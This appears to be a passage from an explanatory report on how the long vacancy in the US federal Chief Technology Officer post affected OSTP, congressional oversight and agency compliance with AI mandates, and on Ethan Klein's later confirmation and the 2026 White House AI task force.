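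She could also delegate to the CTO team. According to Kornbluh's biography, she led the order's implementation, which probably means the day-to-day work, since Reed's post carried the formal authority. Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the AI Council's legal basis but did not abolish the NAIIO, because Congress had created that office by law.

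## What the vacancy did to the office and to AI coordination

Critics of the vacancy complained mainly that OSTP's technology staff lacked a leader with enough standing and that nobody was making the agencies work together on AI. There is some evidence for both complaints, but most of the problems started before Biden took office or had other causes as well.

### Complaints about the empty post

In October 2022, technology executives and former officials told The Washington Post that the vacancy left the government without "a point person" for its main AI and data projects. They also missed having a single official who could explain what technology could do for government.

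The Post named two critics, Robert Atkinson and Adam Kovacevich. Atkinson's think tank and Kovacevich's trade group, the Chamber of Progress, both take money from several large technology companies. Kovacevich called the CTO post "symbolically important" under Obama because it showed that the president wanted to use technology in positive ways. Neither critic named a project that had failed for lack of a CTO.

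The complaint about the lack of a point person was partly justified that autumn. Lynne Parker had left the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO) in August, and Arati Prabhakar had been OSTP director for only a few days. The complaint was weaker a year later, when Biden made Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, responsible for coordinating AI policy. Even the last CTO, Michael Kratsios, was not a full-time point person after July 2020, when he also became the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering.

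Silicon Valley companies still had access to the White House, although they had lost their usual contact there and some critics also thought the link was gone. Alexander Macgillivray was a former technology executive, and Prabhakar dealt with the large AI developers directly.

Kathy Kemper's complaint in The Hill was more about digital services than AI. She wrote that the vacancy left "hundreds of government employees without the proper leadership", so the deputies were in effect working without a chief. Her nonprofit had just held an event for people in this field, with the US chief data scientist on the panel, so she was both knowledgeable about the field and an advocate for it.

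She had thin evidence for her warning that the United States would fall behind other countries. She cited Estonia's online voting and Britain's first place in a United Nations survey of digital government, but the survey dates from 2016, when the United States had a CTO, Megan Smith.

The technology researcher danah boyd argued instead that the government needed a head of engineering more than a CTO. In a company, the CTO usually sets the technical direction, while the head of engineering hires and manages the people who build the systems. If boyd was right, a new CTO would not have solved Kemper's problem, because most government technologists work in agencies that the CTO doesn't run.

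OSTP as a whole grew while the CTO post was vacant. Its staff list for October 2022 had 136 names, according to the Congressional Research Service, nearly twice the number who worked there in February 2020, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of staff. Congress also raised the office's budget from $5 million in fiscal year 2021 to almost $8 million in 2023.

### Less oversight by Congress

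The Congressional Research Service raised the more serious concern that Congress may have less oversight of OSTP, and less say in its policies, when the president doesn't nominate people for its Senate-confirmed posts. Unlike a deputy, who can start work without Senate confirmation, a nominee has to answer senators' questions at a hearing and in writing, and the Senate can delay or reject the nomination.

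The vacancy mattered most in 2022, in the months between Eric Lander's resignation and Prabhakar's arrival. Biden had no associate directors either, so a CTO would have been OSTP's only Senate-confirmed official during those months, when its staff finished the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

How much Congress lost in practice is less clear. Senators had shown little interest in the vacancy when they questioned Prabhakar. Confirming an official also doesn't guarantee that the official's office will answer Congress. In January 2023 Senator Charles Grassley asked Prabhakar for records about OSTP staff whose salaries came from outside the government. Grassley's office still had not received them on February 6, two weeks after his deadline.

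Reed's role probably mattered more for oversight of AI policy than the CTO vacancy did. A deputy chief of staff is much closer to the president than an OSTP deputy is, and presidents of both parties have resisted letting Congress question their closest aides. The executive branch has claimed that Congress cannot force such aides to testify. Congressional committees and the only court to address that claim directly have rejected it, according to the Congressional Research Service. But Biden might well have chosen Reed even with a CTO in place.

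The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could assign specific areas of responsibility by law to associate directors, or to whoever is acting in their place. Congress would then know which official to question about technology even if the president nominated nobody.

### Duties assigned to the CTO

At least two of Biden's executive orders gave the CTO a role while the post was vacant. Neither was about AI, and the vacancy seems to have had little effect on how OSTP carried them out.

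Executive Order 14007, from January 2021, re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. It allowed the president's science adviser to make the CTO a member if the adviser was also OSTP's director. The seat was optional, so the council could work without a CTO. For most of 2022, different people held the adviser and director jobs, so nobody could have used the option.

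In March 2022, Biden signed Executive Order 14067 on digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. In it, he asked OSTP's director and the CTO for a technical evaluation of what agencies would need if the government introduced a digital dollar. OSTP published the evaluation that September, while the CTO post was still vacant.

### The advisory committee's recommendation

The strongest official criticism of the vacancy came from the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), the president's outside advisers on AI. In its *Year 1 Report*, published in May 2023, the committee urged Biden and OSTP to "immediately appoint" both a CTO and a director of the NAIIO. It considered both jobs "critical" to consistent AI policy across the executive branch.

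The committee also said that the NAIIO had lacked a director since Parker's departure, a gap of about nine months or more. For most of its existence, the office had run on the equivalent of three full-time employees, all on loan from other agencies. The committee wanted at least six, on permanent contracts. Congress had authorized more than $1 billion for AI work at several agencies in fiscal year 2021 but had not provided all of it.

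The report is weaker evidence about the CTO post than the word "critical" suggests, because it gives the CTO a single paragraph and doesn't describe any harm from the vacancy. The committee also wrote that offices such as OSTP "successfully coordinate AI", though it thought the government needed more direction. It thought the main difficulty was the number of offices involved. The National Security Council, the National Economic Council, the Domestic Policy Council and OSTP each handled part of technology policy, and their work could overlap.

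A CTO inside OSTP would have had no authority over the other three, so the committee recommended not only filling the vacancies but also appointing a chief responsible AI officer, based in OMB or the NAIIO, to coordinate work across agencies. It also proposed a council of cabinet members and senior White House staff, perhaps led by the vice president.

Biden never appointed a CTO, but he acted on some of this within five months. By October 2023 the NAIIO had a director again, and Executive Order 14110 then provided for a cabinet-level council and chief AI officers in the agencies, where the committee had found that nobody was clearly in charge of AI. The committee may have influenced these decisions, but others had proposed a White House body to coordinate technology policy as early as 2021.

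### Agencies that missed their AI duties

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, has the best figures on AI coordination during the vacancy. It examines three measures with the force of law: Trump's February 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, his December 2020 executive order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020.

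The researchers looked for public evidence that the government had met each requirement in all three. They also searched the records of more than 200 agencies for plans setting out what legal authority each agency had to regulate AI, and for inventories of how each agency used AI itself.

The researchers could verify compliance with fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. Of the agencies they examined, 88 percent had not provided a plan, and roughly half or more had not filed an inventory. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so actual compliance could be higher. But the researchers noted that the president or Congress had required much of this information to be public.

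Ho and his co-authors thought the results suggested "a leadership vacuum and capacity gap at the agency and national level". Their study is the closest thing to evidence that the vacancy harmed AI coordination. The advisory committee cited it when calling for stronger AI leadership in the agencies, but the two sources are not fully independent because Ho also sat on the committee.

It is hard to blame the vacancy for all of this, because the process was already well behind when Biden took office. Trump's 2019 order gave OMB 180 days to tell agencies how to approach regulating private-sector AI. OMB finished the guidance in November 2020, more than a year late, and the agencies could not write their plans until they had it. Kratsios was the confirmed CTO throughout that delay.

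The vacancy could have made more difference to the plans themselves. They were due in May 2021, four months into Biden's term, when a CTO with access to the president might have pressed agencies to deliver them. But Parker had stayed on from the Trump administration and was director of the NAIIO then. The White House therefore had someone who knew what the agencies had to deliver, though like a CTO, she had no power to make them comply.

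OMB also missed a deadline under Biden. The AI in Government Act required it to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI within 270 days, by September 2021. OMB was supposed to coordinate with OSTP, but OMB was responsible for issuing the guidance. It did so in March 2024, when it also carried out Biden's order on AI.

Researchers at Stanford returned to the subject in January 2025 and found better compliance. This is the most useful evidence on the question, because the CTO post was still empty. By then, Biden had set deadlines, agencies had chief AI officers, Reed's council was checking progress, and AI had become a much higher political priority. The comparison is imperfect because the second study covered more recent executive actions, and compliance might have improved even faster with a CTO. Stanford HAI still emphasized the need for senior leadership. But agencies evidently could improve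 a lot without a CTO once the president and OMB pushed them.

The vacancy may have contributed to the poor results of 2021 and 2022, most plausibly by leaving nobody senior to press agencies that missed deadlines. There is no good way to measure that contribution, but unclear responsibilities inside the agencies and delays at OMB explain more of those results.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

Trump's second administration also produced its main AI strategy, the AI Action Plan, without a CTO. It published the plan in July 2025, five months before the Senate confirmed Ethan Klein. OSTP led the work, drew on more than 10,000 public comments and took charge of carrying out the plan, according to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026).

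OSTP did have an experienced technology official as its director. The Senate had confirmed Kratsios, the last CTO before the vacancy, to the post by 74 votes to 25 in March 2025 (White House, *Michael Kratsios Overwhelmingly Confirmed as 13th OSTP Director*, 2025). Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, also shaped the plan, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

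Biden and Trump each issued a major AI policy while the post was empty, and in both cases a confirmed OSTP director with a technical or technology policy background was closely involved. Trump's director, Kratsios, had done the CTO's job before and took over when AI was already at the top of the agenda. Biden's OSTP had neither advantage in 2021, so Trump's Action Plan is weak evidence of whether a CTO would have helped then.

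Congress could also question Kratsios about the plan. At a House hearing in January 2026, Democrats criticized the administration's campaign against AI regulation in the states and abroad (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Congress could question Prabhakar in the same way from the time she took office, which limits how much oversight it lost through the CTO vacancy in the second half of Biden's term.

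### Ethan Klein as CTO

Trump sent Klein's nomination to the Senate on March 10, 2025, for the associate director seat that had been vacant since Kratsios left it in January 2021. The Commerce Committee held a hearing on September 17. The Senate confirmed Klein on December 18 by 53 votes to 43, according to Congress.wiki's *Ethan Klein to Be Associate Director*, an unofficial copy of the record. Klein took office on January 16, 2026.

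The close vote had little to do with Klein, because the Senate voted on a batch of nominees at once and only Republicans voted in favor, according to FedScoop's *Trump's chief technology officer Ethan Klein confirmed by Senate*. Still, the process took nine months, even with a willing nominee and a Senate that the president's party controlled. Biden's White House would have had to expect something similar, or worse, for anyone it nominated late in the term.

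Klein is a nuclear engineer who advised OSTP on emerging technology in Trump's first term and then worked in venture capital. The job covers quantum computing, nuclear energy and biotechnology as well as AI.

In February, Klein argued that the United States should export its AI technology to allies (Axios, *Trump's CTO pushes plan to take U.S. AI abroad*, 2026). He compared AI with nuclear power, where he believed heavy regulation had ended the US lead and sent customers to China and Russia. He also said the Biden administration had focused too much on safety and risk and too little on getting people to use AI. Kratsios, not Klein, led the US delegation to the AI summit in India that month and was due to announce progress on the export program there.

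Klein's other main AI subject has been scientific research. In May he said that AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, would be "transformational" for scientific discovery, according to Route Fifty's *US tech official calls for 'transformational' use of AI in scientific discovery* (2026). He linked this to the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI to speed up research. At a defense technology conference, he said the administration wanted the program to have a first set of automated scientific workflows running within a year and hoped it would eventually double researchers' productivity, according to GovCIO's *White House CTO Outlines Federal AI Agenda*.

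The White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission in July 2026, but Trump had launched the program in November 2025, before Klein took office, so it did not result from Klein's appointment. In public, Klein's work on AI so far has mostly been explaining and promoting the administration's policies. Much of a CTO's work is advice that the public never sees, so he may have had more influence than his public record suggests.

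### Who coordinates AI in 2026

Filling the post did not make the CTO the government's lead official on AI. On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to chair a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

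Klein has no announced role in the group. *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Yildirim, 2026) lists the other reported members as the vice president, the defense and treasury secretaries and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Kratsios is not listed either, but the list may be incomplete, and he or Klein could still contribute through staff work.

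The task force has 120 days to work out how much responsibility the federal government should take for AI development and what Congress should do. It has no budget or legal powers of its own and answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Biden's AI Council also depended on the president's authority and had a chair from his inner circle. Both presidents put senior figures from outside OSTP in charge of coordinating AI, though Trump had a CTO and Biden did not.

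The White House has also sought closer ties with the Commerce Department's AI safety center. Officials at the center were told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The arrangement raised concerns about the center's independence.
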